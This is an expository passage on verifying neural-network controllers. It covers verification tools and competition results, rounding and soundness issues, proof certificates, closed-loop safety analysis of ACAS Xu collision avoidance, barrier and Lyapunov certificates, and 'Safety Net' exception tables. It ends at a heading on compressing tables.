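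A tighter bound can make the split unnecessary. The tool alpha-beta-CROWN encloses each unit's output between two linear functions of its input. In this example, relu(x) is never more than (x + 1)/2, and relu(−x) is never more than (1 − x)/2. Adding them gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1.

The two x terms cancel because the bounds record how each unit depends on the input, which plain ranges do not. In deeper networks, the bounds are somewhat loose at every layer, so the tool still has to split the problem into parts. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, the tool can process tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor.

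A tool can split either the range of an input, as above, or the state of a unit. Splitting input ranges works well for the ACAS Xu networks because they have only five inputs. An image network can have thousands of inputs, and halving the range of each one just once would produce far too many pieces to check, so tools usually split units in such networks.

Several things keep the number of cases far below 2 to the power 300. Over a small range of inputs, the bounds often show that a unit is always active or always inactive, so the verifier doesn't need to split it into two cases. If a bound settles one side of the first split, half of the combinations need no further checking. A property that holds by a wide margin needs only rough bounds. When a property is false, a quick search often finds a counterexample before the verifier attempts a proof.

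One benchmark in the annual verification competition uses a program called ReluSplitter to make networks harder to verify. Ladner and colleagues explain that the program rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has fewer units whose state is fixed. The difficulty of verifying a network therefore depends partly on how the network is written.

The original checks of the ACAS Xu properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In July 2026, the French tool PyRAT took less than three seconds to prove each of the first 46 ACAS Xu instances it was given.

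### What the tools can verify

The competition runs each tool on benchmarks, which are groups of related instances. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones, which fewer teams had voted to include. The smallest network, in a synthetic benchmark for testing the tools themselves, had about 100 parameters, and the largest, an image classifier, had 138 million.

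The 2026 competition had 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and six extended ones. The regular benchmarks contained 3,373 instances. The table shows the eight tools that either competed in both years or reached the top three in 2026. The benchmarks changed between the two years, so the numbers solved are not directly comparable.

| Tool | Solved in 2025 | Incorrect in 2025 | Solved in 2026 | Incorrect in 2026 |
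|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 2,575 | 0 | 3,164 (94%) | 1 |
| Vibecheck | did not compete | did not compete | 3,108 (92%) | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 0 | 2,679 (79%) | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 5 | 2,637 (78%) | 94 |
| NNV | 1,101 | 0 | 1,991 (59%) | 0 |
| CORA | 1,872 | 2 | 1,776 (53%) | 1 |
| nnenum | 1,596 | 0 | 1,378 (41%) | 58 |
| SobolBox | 1,439 | 55 | 559 (17%) | 2 |

Vibecheck, a tool written by AI, took second place in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It finished ahead of tools that research groups had developed over many years, and the judges found none of its answers incorrect.

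A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. In 2026 alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of those properties allowed only a single pixel to change. No tool proved any of the 45 properties of three networks that recognise traffic signs, each with fewer than two million parameters, but the tools found counterexamples to 36.

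The ACAS Xu benchmark is now nearly too easy for the best verification tools. It has 186 instances, because the organisers check the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. Three tools solved every instance within the time limit of about two minutes, proving that the property held in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47. Even SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool for teaching and comparison, solved 92.

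Most of the 47 violations concern property 2. A network violates it by ranking "clear of conflict" as the worst choice when the other aircraft is more than nine nautical miles away and barely moving, which results in an unnecessary turn. Some of the other violations arise from applying a property too widely. The 2017 study excluded three networks from its check of property 3. Those networks cover aircraft that have at least a minute before they come close in altitude, so "clear of conflict" can be sensible advice even when the other aircraft is straight ahead. The competition includes those networks and counts their answers as violations.

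### Rounding errors and software bugs

A proof can also be wrong because computers store most numbers with limited precision, which means the order of operations can change the result. In the 32-bit arithmetic that many networks use, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the computer cannot store 100,000,001 exactly and rounds it down. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1.

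This affects both the verifier and the network. The verifier may compute an upper bound that is slightly too low or a lower bound that is slightly too high, and so may prove a property that is false. A tool can prevent this by always rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down. The network may also produce different outputs on different computers, because their processors add numbers in different orders. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues encountered counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another.

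PyRAT's developers say that it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but they do not claim this for graphics processors, which give modern tools much of their speed.

Ordinary bugs have caused far more errors. Agate, a new tool in 2026, received 955 penalties, partly because of a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 incorrect results, 86 of them on a single sentence-classification benchmark.

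Competition organisers have added benchmarks designed to catch such errors. One turns SAT puzzles with known answers into networks, using the same idea as the proof of NP-completeness. Another, SoundnessBench, contains hidden counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss. The alpha-beta-CROWN team designed it, and their tool gave its only incorrect result of the year on that benchmark.

Most benchmarks have no known answers, so a tool can score points for an incorrect proof. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample, or the tool that reported a proof gets the points. On a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image network, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while the overall winner reported 123. ACT finished tenth overall and gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. Its 200 proofs may all be correct,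 but the benchmark's creators had removed most of the instances with known counterexamples and warned that the benchmark might fail to expose unsound tools.

### Proofs that others can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A claim that no counterexample exists is much harder to check, unless the verifier also produces a proof certificate, which records its reasoning in a form that a simpler program can check.

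For the network with two units, a certificate could be very short. It would record the split at x = 0 and a contradiction for each half. Where x is at least 0, y equals x, which is at most 1, but a counterexample would need y to be greater than 1. The other half is similar. The checker only has to confirm that the two halves cover the whole range and that the arithmetic is right, and it can use exact fractions to avoid rounding. The verifier's reason for choosing that split doesn't matter. For an ACAS Xu network, the certificate might contain thousands of splits, but the checker would still perform the same simple steps.

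Ladner and colleagues name certificates for all reported proofs as a long-term goal of the competition. Experience with SAT solvers suggests that producing certificates will make verification somewhat slower. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) entered two versions of its solver Mallob in the annual SAT solver contest. The version that checked its proofs as it ran solved significantly fewer problems but gave much greater confidence in the results. The two versions also used different solvers internally, which may explain part of the difference.

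Certificates would become more important if AI continues to write verifiers as good as Vibecheck. A research group that builds a tool over ten years comes to know its code well, while a tool that an AI model wrote in two months may contain parts that nobody has read closely. With a certificate, engineers need to trust only the checker, which can be small enough to verify formally.

For the drug-dosing controller Vancomycert, Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, checked a condition on the network's doses, and the proof assistant Rocq used that condition to prove that the patient stays within the limit. Rocq checks every step of its own proof, but it imports Marabou's result as an axiom, a statement it accepts without proof. If a bug led Marabou to approve an unsafe network, Rocq would still accept the final theorem.

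Sirman and colleagues also had to replace two irrational numbers in the condition with slightly larger or smaller approximations, because the language they used to describe the property cannot express irrational numbers. They calculated the approximations separately and entered them by hand on the command line. Whether each should be larger or smaller than the true value depends on how quickly the patient absorbs and clears the drug. A mistake in these values could weaken the condition that Marabou checks.

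Doing the whole proof in Rocq would avoid the handover, but proof assistants were not built for objects as large as neural networks. Daggitt (2026) warns that writing down a network may crash the proof assistant, since even "small" networks can have tens of millions of parameters. An ACAS Xu network has only 13,305, so it might be small enough, but a proof assistant would still search for the proof far more slowly than a dedicated tool. The dedicated tool could instead find the proof and produce a certificate for the proof assistant to check.

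### What ten properties leave open

Even with perfect verification tools, the ten properties would cover only part of what a collision-avoidance system has to get right. Each ACAS Xu network accepts distances up to 60,760 feet, all directions and headings, and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second, with a minimum of 100 for the aircraft using the system. Property 3 covers about 0.5 percent of the distances, 1.9 percent of the directions, 0.7 percent of the headings and a fifth of each speed range. Multiplying these fractions gives about one part in 40 million of the network's inputs.

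Property 7 covers every input of its network, but it forbids only two of the five advisories. A network that always returned "clear of conflict" would satisfy it and never prevent a collision.

The small region in property 3 also comes very late in an encounter. The two aircraft are approaching each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cover the last 1,800 feet in less than a second. A strong turn begun then would move an aircraft sideways by only about 22 feet. At a distance of 20,000 feet, about ten seconds would remain, and the same turn would move it more than 2,500 feet. Property 3 doesn't apply there, so a network could satisfy it while advising "clear of conflict" during the seconds when a turn would help most.

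The 2026 competition included new properties. One set contains 50 monotonicity requirements, meaning that an output must move in only one direction as an input grows. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50. Ladner and colleagues do not describe the individual requirements, so it is unclear whether a safe controller would need to meet them.

For most encounters, nobody has written down the correct advisory as a simple inequality. But the original table contains an answer for every grid point, and Christensen and colleagues used the tables of two simpler systems to check networks. However, an advisory that is right on its own can still be part of a dangerous sequence, and simulated flights with the ACAS Xu networks have ended in collisions.

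## ACAS Xu in simulated flight: from correct outputs to safe motion

The ten ACAS Xu properties are all open-loop, meaning that each concerns a single output from a single network. In flight, the system gives a new advisory every second as the aircraft move, and a sequence of advisories can end in a collision even if each one is acceptable on its own. For example, suppose a turn in either direction would avoid an approaching aircraft. If the networks alternate between weak left and weak right, the heading swings by 1.5 degrees and back, and the aircraft flies almost straight on.

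To rule this out, engineers have to prove a closed-loop property. This is difficult because the vehicle's physics and the network's decisions keep affecting each other, as Tran, Xiang and Johnson (2020) explain in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*.

### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the 45 networks keep two aircraft apart. They made assumptions that favoured the system. Its sensors are perfect, its own aircraft follows every advisory exactly and immediately, and the other aircraft flies straight. Both keep a constant speed. If the system's own aircraft is at position (x, y) with speed v and heading φ, its motion follows

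dx/dt = v cos φ, dy/dt = v sin φ, dφ/dt = u,

where u is the turn rate in the current advisory: 0, 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, to the left or right.

An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, just outside the networks' range. It counts as a collision if they come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation, which aviation specialists call a near mid-air collision. The aircraft either stay at the same altitude or converge in altitude at a steady rate.

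There are infinitely many starting positions, so nobody can simulate them all. Bak and Tran made the problem finite by adding a step that rounds the positions, headings and speeds to a grid before they reach the network. The network then gives the same advisory everywhere in a grid cell, so running it once per cell is enough to find that advisory. They also worked backwards from the collisions, which occupy a much smaller region than the possible starting positions.

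For example, suppose a robot moves along a straight track towards a wall. Every second, its controller chooses "go", which brings the robot 10 metres closer, or "stop", which leaves it where it is. A distance of less than 10 metres counts as a collision. The robot can only enter that zone if the controller chooses "go" when the robot is between 10 and 20 metres away. If the grid has 10-metre cells and the controller receives the centre of the current cell, it receives every distance in that range as 15 metres. If it chooses "stop" at 15 metres, a robot that starts outside the collision zone can never enter it.

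For the aircraft, the search has five steps:

1. Divide all possible collisions into small sets, according to the aircraft's positions, headings and speeds, the last advisory, and whether the altitude difference is changing.
2. For one set, calculate where the aircraft must have been a second earlier. This calculation is exact for each set.
3. Run the network on every grid cell that overlaps those earlier positions. The choice of network depends on the advisory before that, so try all five possibilities.
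4. Discard the cells where the network gives a different advisory from the one assumed, because no flight could have passed through them on the way to this collision.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the remaining cells. If none are left, the rounded system cannot reach this set of collisions. If a cell lies more than 60,760 feet out, the search has found a complete path from a valid start to a collision.

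Bak and Tran proved that this method is sound, meaning that if the search finds no path to any of the sets, the system with rounding is safe. They also proved a form of completeness. If engineers keep making the grid finer, they will eventually either prove the rounded system safe or find a collision in the original system, which has no rounding.

A safety proof for the rounded system doesn't prove that the original is safe. The robot's original controller receives the exact distance, so it might choose "stop" at 15 metres but "go" at 19, which takes the robot to 9 metres. Collisions found in the rounded system are easier to check in the original, because the researchers can rerun the encounter without rounding from the starting point the search found.

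Engineers could close this gap by building the rounding step into the aircraft, so that the proof applies to the controller that flies. Bak and Tran suggest that this could make certification easier, usually with only a small loss of performance. The networks would then behave like a large table but need far less memory.

### Collisions in under a minute

The first grid used steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. It divided the collisions into 4 positions, 11 speeds for the system's own aircraft, 12 for the other aircraft, 240 headings, 5 previous advisories and 2 altitude cases, which makes 1,267,200 starting sets. The search usually took less than a minute to find a collision. When Bak and Tran replayed the encounters with the original networks, the aircraft still collided. They describe four collisions in detail, two from this search and two from later searches over narrower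 ranges of speed:

| Own speed (ft/s) | Other aircraft's speed (ft/s) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The system advised a turn as soon as the other aircraft came into range, but they still passed within 309 feet |
| 114 | 1,100 | The system turned its own aircraft back into the other's path |
| 964 | 1,198 | The system kept advising right turns until the collision |
| 111 | 390 | Late in the encounter, the advice switched from weak left to strong right |

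In the second case, the other aircraft approaches from behind. The system advises "clear of conflict" for the first seven seconds, then a weak right turn for the next 47. The aircraft end up 254 feet apart. Given their starting positions and speeds, they would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if both had flown straight, so the system caused the collision.

The fourth case probably results from how the network receives the direction of the other aircraft, which is as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees. When the other aircraft passes directly behind, this number jumps from one end of the range to the other, although the actual direction has hardly changed. The advisory switched at exactly that moment. A check of individual outputs could easily miss this, because each of the two advisories may look reasonable for the angle the network received.

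The third case barely counts as a collision. The aircraft are 498.5 feet apart when they reach the same altitude, just inside the 500-foot limit. A slightly different model of the turn could have put them outside it.

Most of the collisions involve a slow aircraft and a very fast one, so Bak and Tran tried to prove safety for fast aircraft only. With a finer grid, they succeeded for own speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million starting sets and took about 32 minutes. It did not extend to much lower speeds, since the collision at 964 feet per second lies just below that range.

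Even 1,000 feet per second is about 590 knots, faster than airliners normally cruise, so the proof leaves out most of the speeds at which uncrewed aircraft fly. It also covers only the rounded system and checks for collisions just once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 2,000 feet per second can be 1,000 feet apart at one check, pass through each other, and be 1,000 feet apart again at the next. Bak and Tran say standard methods could extend the analysis to the time between checks.

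If the system collides with another aircraft that never turns, even with perfect sensors, the cause cannot be sensor noise or an unlucky manoeuvre, which makes the collision more convincing evidence of a flaw. A proof of safety under the same favourable assumptions is less convincing because it does not cover cases where the other aircraft turns or a pilot reacts late.

The study shows that researchers could analyze these networks for years, and prove many statements about their outputs, without establishing that the networks prevent collisions. It does not show that any aircraft flying today is unsafe, because the networks were early research prototypes and not part of a system in service.

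### What random simulation would have found

Designers usually evaluate collision-avoidance systems by simulating large numbers of encounters and comparing the collisions with and without the system. A system can do well on this measure while causing some collisions, as long as it prevents more. An earlier study had tested the compressed networks in 1.5 million encounters, with realistic manoeuvres and sensor noise, and estimated a collision probability of about 1 in 10,000. That estimate could not show whether the noise or the networks caused the collisions.

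Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters for each altitude case, under idealised assumptions. At equal altitude, the batches averaged 17.07 collisions, or about one in every 88,000 encounters. With changing altitude, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none. These rates do not measure the risk in real airspace, because the researchers drew speeds and directions evenly from the whole permitted range.

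A single batch of simulations would probably have shown that the system was unsafe at equal altitude, but not the full range of speeds at which collisions could happen. In 150 million simulations at equal altitude, no collision occurred when the aircraft's own speed was above 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found one at 882. An engineer relying on the simulations might have concluded that an aircraft flying at 600 feet per second was safe.

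### Calculating forwards

Most other tools for closed-loop verification use reachability analysis, which works forwards from the starting states to compute the set of states the system could reach. In each round, they bound the commands the network can output, then enclose every movement the vehicle could make before the next command. This works on the original network without rounding, but each enclosure is slightly too large, and the excess can build up.

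Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how four such tools performed on 12 benchmarks. All the controllers are small, with no more than a thousand units, five hidden layers, 12 inputs and nine outputs. Tools can analyse much larger networks on their own. Five of the benchmarks give an idea of what the tools can do:

| Benchmark | Starting set | Time | Result |
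|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance from a braking car | Gap of 79 to 100 m, own speed of 30 to 30.2 m/s | 5 s | All four tools proved it |
| Quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) climbing to a set height | Positions and velocities within 0.4 of zero, no tilt or rotation | 5 s | Two tools proved it |
| Vertical collision avoidance | Other aircraft 129 to 133 feet below, four rates of descent | 10 s | Depends on the rate of descent and the pilot |
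| Cart balancing a pole | Cart within 0.1 m of the centre, pole within 0.1 radians of upright | 10 s | One tool proved it, for a smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | 70 to 106 m away along each axis | 40 s | No tool proved it for the full starting set |

Whether a tool can complete a proof depends heavily on the size of the starting set. For the quadrotor, JuliaReach could complete a proof only when the range of each starting position and velocity was 100 times smaller. CROWN-Reach, which builds on alpha-beta-CROWN, completed the proof for the full ranges by dividing the starting set into 1,024 pieces, and took almost an hour to cover five seconds of flight.

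The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof covering 10 seconds requires 500 rounds, over which small errors can grow. For the spacecraft, simulations suggest that the controller works, but the computed set "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the requirement, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on the spacecraft's position. There is also little room for error, because at the nearest starting point the limit is about 0.403 metres per second and the spacecraft may already be travelling at 0.396.

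The vertical collision-avoidance benchmark, a relative of ACAS Xu, advises pilots to climb or descend. For most advisories, the pilot can choose among several accelerations. The system meets its requirement for two of the four rates of descent if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but for only one if the pilot always chooses the worst. The requirement is strict. The aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically during the first 10 seconds, when they are still at least 15 seconds from meeting, so a violation is not yet a near-collision.

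Engineers can make verification easier by training the controller for it. One benchmark has two controllers for the same robot, which must drive around an obstacle to a goal. The designers trained one on individual states, as is usual, and the other on whole sets of states. The tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and just over two seconds for the second.

The organisers used the same 12 benchmarks in 2025 and 2026, and the lists of proved, refuted and unresolved cases barely changed. JuliaReach became much faster, but closed-loop verification has not improved as rapidly as open-loop verification has in recent competitions.

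### Certificates: proving one step instead of many

To avoid computing the whole trajectory, an engineer can look for a certificate, a function that assigns a number to every state, and prove a condition on how that number can change in a single step. If the condition holds throughout a region, induction extends it to any number of steps.

A barrier certificate proves that a vehicle never enters an unsafe state. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, give three conditions for such a function B, where g(s) is the state that follows s:

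- B(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
- B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- B(g(s)) ≤ λB(s) for every state that is not unsafe, with λ a constant between 0 and 1.

The vehicle starts with B at or below zero. The third condition keeps B there, because λ times a non-positive number is also non-positive. The second condition then ensures that the vehicle never reaches an unsafe state.

The braking car from the TCAS II example shows where such a function might come from. Let d be the distance to a stationary obstacle, v the speed and a the braking deceleration. A natural choice is

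B = v² / 2a − d,

the stopping distance minus the distance available. If B is at or below zero, the car can still stop in time. Suppose that the controller makes a decision every 0.1 seconds and brakes whenever B is at least −0.1v. If it doesn't brake, the car travels 0.1v metres before the next decision, which raises B by 0.1v and leaves it below zero. If it brakes, the stopping distance and the available distance shrink by the same amount, so B does not change. Either way, a B that starts at or below zero stays there. That is slightly weaker than the third condition, which also covers states where B is already positive, but it is all the induction needs.

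A Lyapunov function proves that a vehicle settles at a target, such as a drone returning to a hover. It works like a measure of energy, and is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. In the version used by *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, the function V must satisfy

V(g(s)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(s)

for some κ between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.1, V falls by at least 10 percent at every step, and after 50 steps it has fallen to about half a percent of its starting value.

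This condition usually holds only near the target, so the engineer also has to show that the vehicle stays in the region where it holds. The tutorial's solution is to choose a box around the target and a limit ρ. For every state in the box with V below ρ, the verifier checks that V decreases and that the next state is still in the box. Since V keeps decreasing, it stays below ρ. These conditions are all inequalities over a box, so the tools that check the ACAS Xu properties can check them too.

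Finding a suitable function is the hard part. According to *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026), researchers usually train a second neural network on sample states to serve as the certificate, then verify it over the whole region. If the verifier finds a counterexample, they can add it to the training data and try again. The certificate can come from an unreliable process, because only the final check has to be sound. If the search fails, the controller may still be safe.

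### How large a system can be

Many of the 2026 results concern systems with few state variables. For example, *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* describes a controller trained to hold an iron ball in the air with a magnet, and proves that the ball settles at the right height. That system has three state variables.

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports that, for a ring of connected units, the region with a guarantee fills 86.88 percent of the box under study with two state variables, 6.06 percent with six and 0.85 percent with eight. Much of this decline is geometric, because the largest ball that fits in a box fills 79 percent of it in two dimensions but only 1.6 percent in eight. Still, a guarantee that covers less than 1 percent of the box is of limited use unless the vehicle reliably starts inside the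 guaranteed region.

In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) scaled a related kind of certificate to a quadrotor model with ten state variables. The certificate proves that different flight paths converge. If two paths and the shortest connection between them stay within the region, which extends 10 metres from the centre in each direction, a suitably defined distance between the paths shrinks by about 10 percent per second. Training the controller and certificate together took 644 seconds.

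However, the proof does not show that the quadrotor stays in the region, and some simulated flights left it before returning. It also places no limit on the controller's commands, which could exceed what the motors can deliver. Harapanahalli and colleagues leave both problems to future work.

Verification can handle much larger systems if they are monotone, meaning that raising any state variable or input never lowers any part of the next state. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, used this property to certify a traffic network with 1,000 state variables and an oscillator network with 13,659. Their method also requires that an unsafe state remain unsafe if any of its variables increases. Congestion meets this condition because adding cars to a jammed road does not clear it, but an obstacle on the road violates it, since increasing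 a car's position may put the car past the obstacle. Alavi and colleagues point out that engineers can rewrite any system as a larger monotone one, but this does not remove the condition on unsafe states.

### Every theorem depends on its equations

The proof of the car's barrier certificate is correct, but it assumes a dry road, on which the car decelerates at 6 metres per second squared. At 25 metres per second, the controller starts braking when the obstacle is 52 to 55 metres away. On a wet road that halves the braking force, B rises while the car brakes, and the car hits the obstacle at more than 17 metres per second.

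Even the timing of a controller's updates can reverse a verification result. In the ARCH competition, three tools proved that a controller swings a pendulum into a given range within half a second and keeps it there until the end of the first second. The fourth tool, immrax, found a violation. The benchmark's controller updates its commands every 0.05 seconds and holds each one in between, but immrax can only analyse controllers that update continuously. It therefore analysed a different system, so both results can be right.

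Some benchmark models do not describe any real vehicle. The competition's airplane has a mass of 1 and a gravitational acceleration of 1, and its controller sets the forces on it directly, without engines or wing flaps. This is reasonable for comparing tools, but a proof about this airplane would provide little evidence about a real one. (All the tools run on this benchmark found violations.) Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark in which the quadrotor's equations are themselves a neural network, trained to imitate a simpler set of equations because verifiers handle such networks well. Whether a proof applies to a real drone then depends on how closely the network matches the original equations and how closely those match the drone.

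Engineers can allow for some of this uncertainty by adding a disturbance to the model. Suppose that wind or modelling errors can raise a Lyapunov function by at most ν per step. The condition becomes

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(s) + ν.

If ν is no more than κρ, V can never rise above ρ, so the vehicle stays in its region under any disturbance within that limit. With κ = 0.1 and ρ = 50, the disturbance can add as much as 5 to V at every step. The equivalent for the car is to assume the weaker braking of a wet road and start braking at about 104 metres. This covers both dry and wet roads, but the car brakes earlier than it usually needs to, and the assumption would still fail on ice.

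The surroundings can also change after the proof is complete. When a new obstacle appears in an area where a robot already has a valid certificate, Lv and colleagues' method repairs only the part of the certificate around the obstacle, changing the controller there if necessary. The method succeeded with all five new obstacles in each of four test systems, and took tens of seconds on average. That may be fast enough for a mining robot that passes the same new rock every day, but a car at motorway speed would have to stop and wait for the repair. The repair also relies on the robot's perception system to locate the obstacle, so the new proof depends on the accuracy of that measurement.

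## Safety Nets: checking a network against every entry of a table

A Safety Net uses the original ACAS X table as the specification for a network trained to imitate it. Engineers run the network on every grid point, compare its advisory with the table's, and store the disagreements in a small table of exceptions. In operation, the system checks the exceptions first and runs the network only if it finds no entry there.

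### How it works

Suppose that the robot approaching a wall, from the previous section, has a table with four entries, and that a network trained to imitate them gets one wrong:

| Distance | Table | Network | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | stop | stop | none |
| 15 m | stop | go | stop |
| 25 m | go | go | none |
| 35 m | go | go | none |

If the robot measures 19 metres, the system rounds this to 15, the nearest grid point, finds the exception and stops. If it measures 23 metres, the system rounds to 25, finds no exception and runs the network, which correctly chooses "go".

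More generally, let T be the table, π the network, q(x) the grid point nearest to the measurement x, and E the set of grid points where π and T disagree. The Safety Net returns

T(q(x)) if q(x) is in E, and π(q(x)) otherwise.

Outside E, π agrees with T, so the result is T(q(x)) in both cases. This proof works for any network, however inaccurate, though a less accurate one makes the list of exceptions longer. The Safety Net therefore behaves exactly like the table with rounded inputs, so the network's only purpose is to save memory.

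Engineers normally hold back part of the data to test how a network handles examples it has not seen. Christensen, Stefani and their co-workers at the German Aerospace Center instead trained and tested their networks on the same complete set of grid points, because rounding leaves no unseen inputs. They wanted the networks to memorise the data, which is usually a fault.

Running a small network on every grid point is fast. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, added a step that rounds inputs to a grid to two networks modelled on those of ACAS Xu. Each network then had 860,672 possible inputs, and checking all of them took less than a second on one processor core. A verifier that analyses the network's internal calculations needed 171 seconds to prove one property of the larger network. With rounding, that property concerned only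 60 grid points.

This method also avoids the rounding errors that affect verifiers, but only if engineers run the check on the software and hardware that the aircraft will use, or on an accurate simulation of them. Otherwise, rounding differences on the aircraft's computer could reverse the order of two advisories with nearly equal scores, and the list of exceptions would not include that error.

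### Boxes or grid points

The first Safety Net for ACAS Xu used unrounded inputs. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) divided the space between the grid points into boxes with a grid point at each corner. A network passed the check for a box if every advisory it could give inside the box was one that the table gives at one of the box's corners. Where the verifiers could not confirm this, the system stored the box and used the table there.

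This guarantee covers every point in a box, but it is loose where the corner advisories differ. In about 87 percent of the boxes, the table gives the same advisory at all corners, so the network must give that advisory throughout. In the rest, the network may give any of the corner advisories anywhere in the box. If the table gives "strong left" at one corner and "strong right" at another, the network can switch between them at any point inside and still pass.

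The proofs also took much longer than running the network on a grid. For each of three network designs, a fast bound-propagation tool needed about 15 minutes, and slower exact tools then spent between 48 and 63 hours on the boxes it had left undecided. Damour and colleagues kept the number of boxes to 304,000 by fixing both aircraft's speeds and assuming they had already lost vertical separation. Allowing the speeds to vary would have produced about 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many, and at the same rate the exact tools would have needed eight to ten months. The researchers justified the fixed speeds by arguing that slower aircraft usually get the same advisories, which is plausible but not a proof.

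Christensen and colleagues rounded to grid points instead, so they needed no verifier. Their version gives an exact result for each grid point, and the rounding determines the results in between.

### The 2026 results

The German team built Safety Nets for two simplified, publicly available systems, a horizontal one that advises turns and a vertical one that advises climbs and descents. Sizes are in mebibytes (MiB), about 5 percent larger than megabytes. The last row is a calculation for comparison.

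| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Grid points in total | 2,151,680 | 36,481,185 |
| Points where network and table agree | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Size of the Safety Net | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain table with one byte per advisory | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

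Training took 77 hours for the horizontal system and 269 hours for the vertical one. An advisory takes less than a tenth of a millisecond to compute, and the system needs only one per second.

Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GiB (4,096 MiB) that they say a table-based ACAS X would need. The Safety Nets are about 860 and 18 times smaller than that. But the 4 GiB figure is for the full system, while the Safety Nets reproduce two much smaller tables. As the last row shows, listing the right advisory for every grid point would take less than half as much memory as the horizontal Safety Net and less than a sixth as much as the vertical one. The lists would also be correct at every grid point without training a network.

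The exceptions take up so much space because each has to record which grid point it belongs to. In a plain table, an entry's position already gives that information. A vertical exception occupies about 280 bytes on average, so storing 2.23 percent of the points costs roughly

0.0223 × 280 ≈ 6 bytes per grid point,

compared with one byte in the plain table. A more compact format would need only 17 bytes per exception, and the researchers estimate that it would shrink the vertical Safety Net to about 20 MiB. That beats one byte per advisory, but a plain table can be compressed too. Nine advisories fit into half a byte, which brings the vertical table down to about 17 MiB.

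### Would it help the full system?

A list of advisories leaves out something that the real system uses. ACAS Xu's sensors are imperfect, so it considers several possible states of the encounter and weights each by its probability. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that it then adds up the weighted scores for each advisory. Suppose the system considers one state 60 percent likely and another 40 percent likely, with these expected costs:

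| | State A (60%) | State B (40%) | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 10 | 200 | 86 |
| Turn right | 12 | 11 | 11.6 |

Suppose the system is unsure which of two states it is in. The best advisory in the more likely state is to turn left, but turning right is much safer overall. The system cannot work this out from a table that lists only the best advisory for each state. It needs a score for each advisory, and it also combines these scores when several aircraft are nearby. The table that Julian and colleagues compressed therefore held five scores for each of 120 million grid points, or 600 million numbers.

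The 2026 Safety Nets have the same limitation as the plain list. The researchers trained their networks to pick only the best advisory because this greatly reduced the number of exceptions. They could have trained the networks on the scores instead, but checking that the highest-ranked advisory is right does not verify the scores. Two networks can agree on the best advisory at every grid point and still choose differently when the system adds up scores from several points.

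The full system is also much larger. The simplified version fixes both horizontal speeds at 200 feet per second (about 118 knots), while the standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a similar grid for the whole standard would have about 1.2 billion states in each partition, the part of the table that one network covers. With 40 partitions, a plain table would need 48 GB even at one byte per advisory, too much for the current flight management computer they cite, which has 512 MB of memory.

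A Safety Net might not fit in 512 MB either. In the compact format, an exception with five coordinates would need 21 bytes, so that memory could hold about 24 million of them. To fit, the networks could disagree with the table at no more than one grid point in 2,000, even if they took up no memory themselves. The horizontal networks disagreed at about one in 290, on a problem with two fewer inputs. The researchers warn against treating their sizes as estimates for a certified system.

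### Compressing the table without a network

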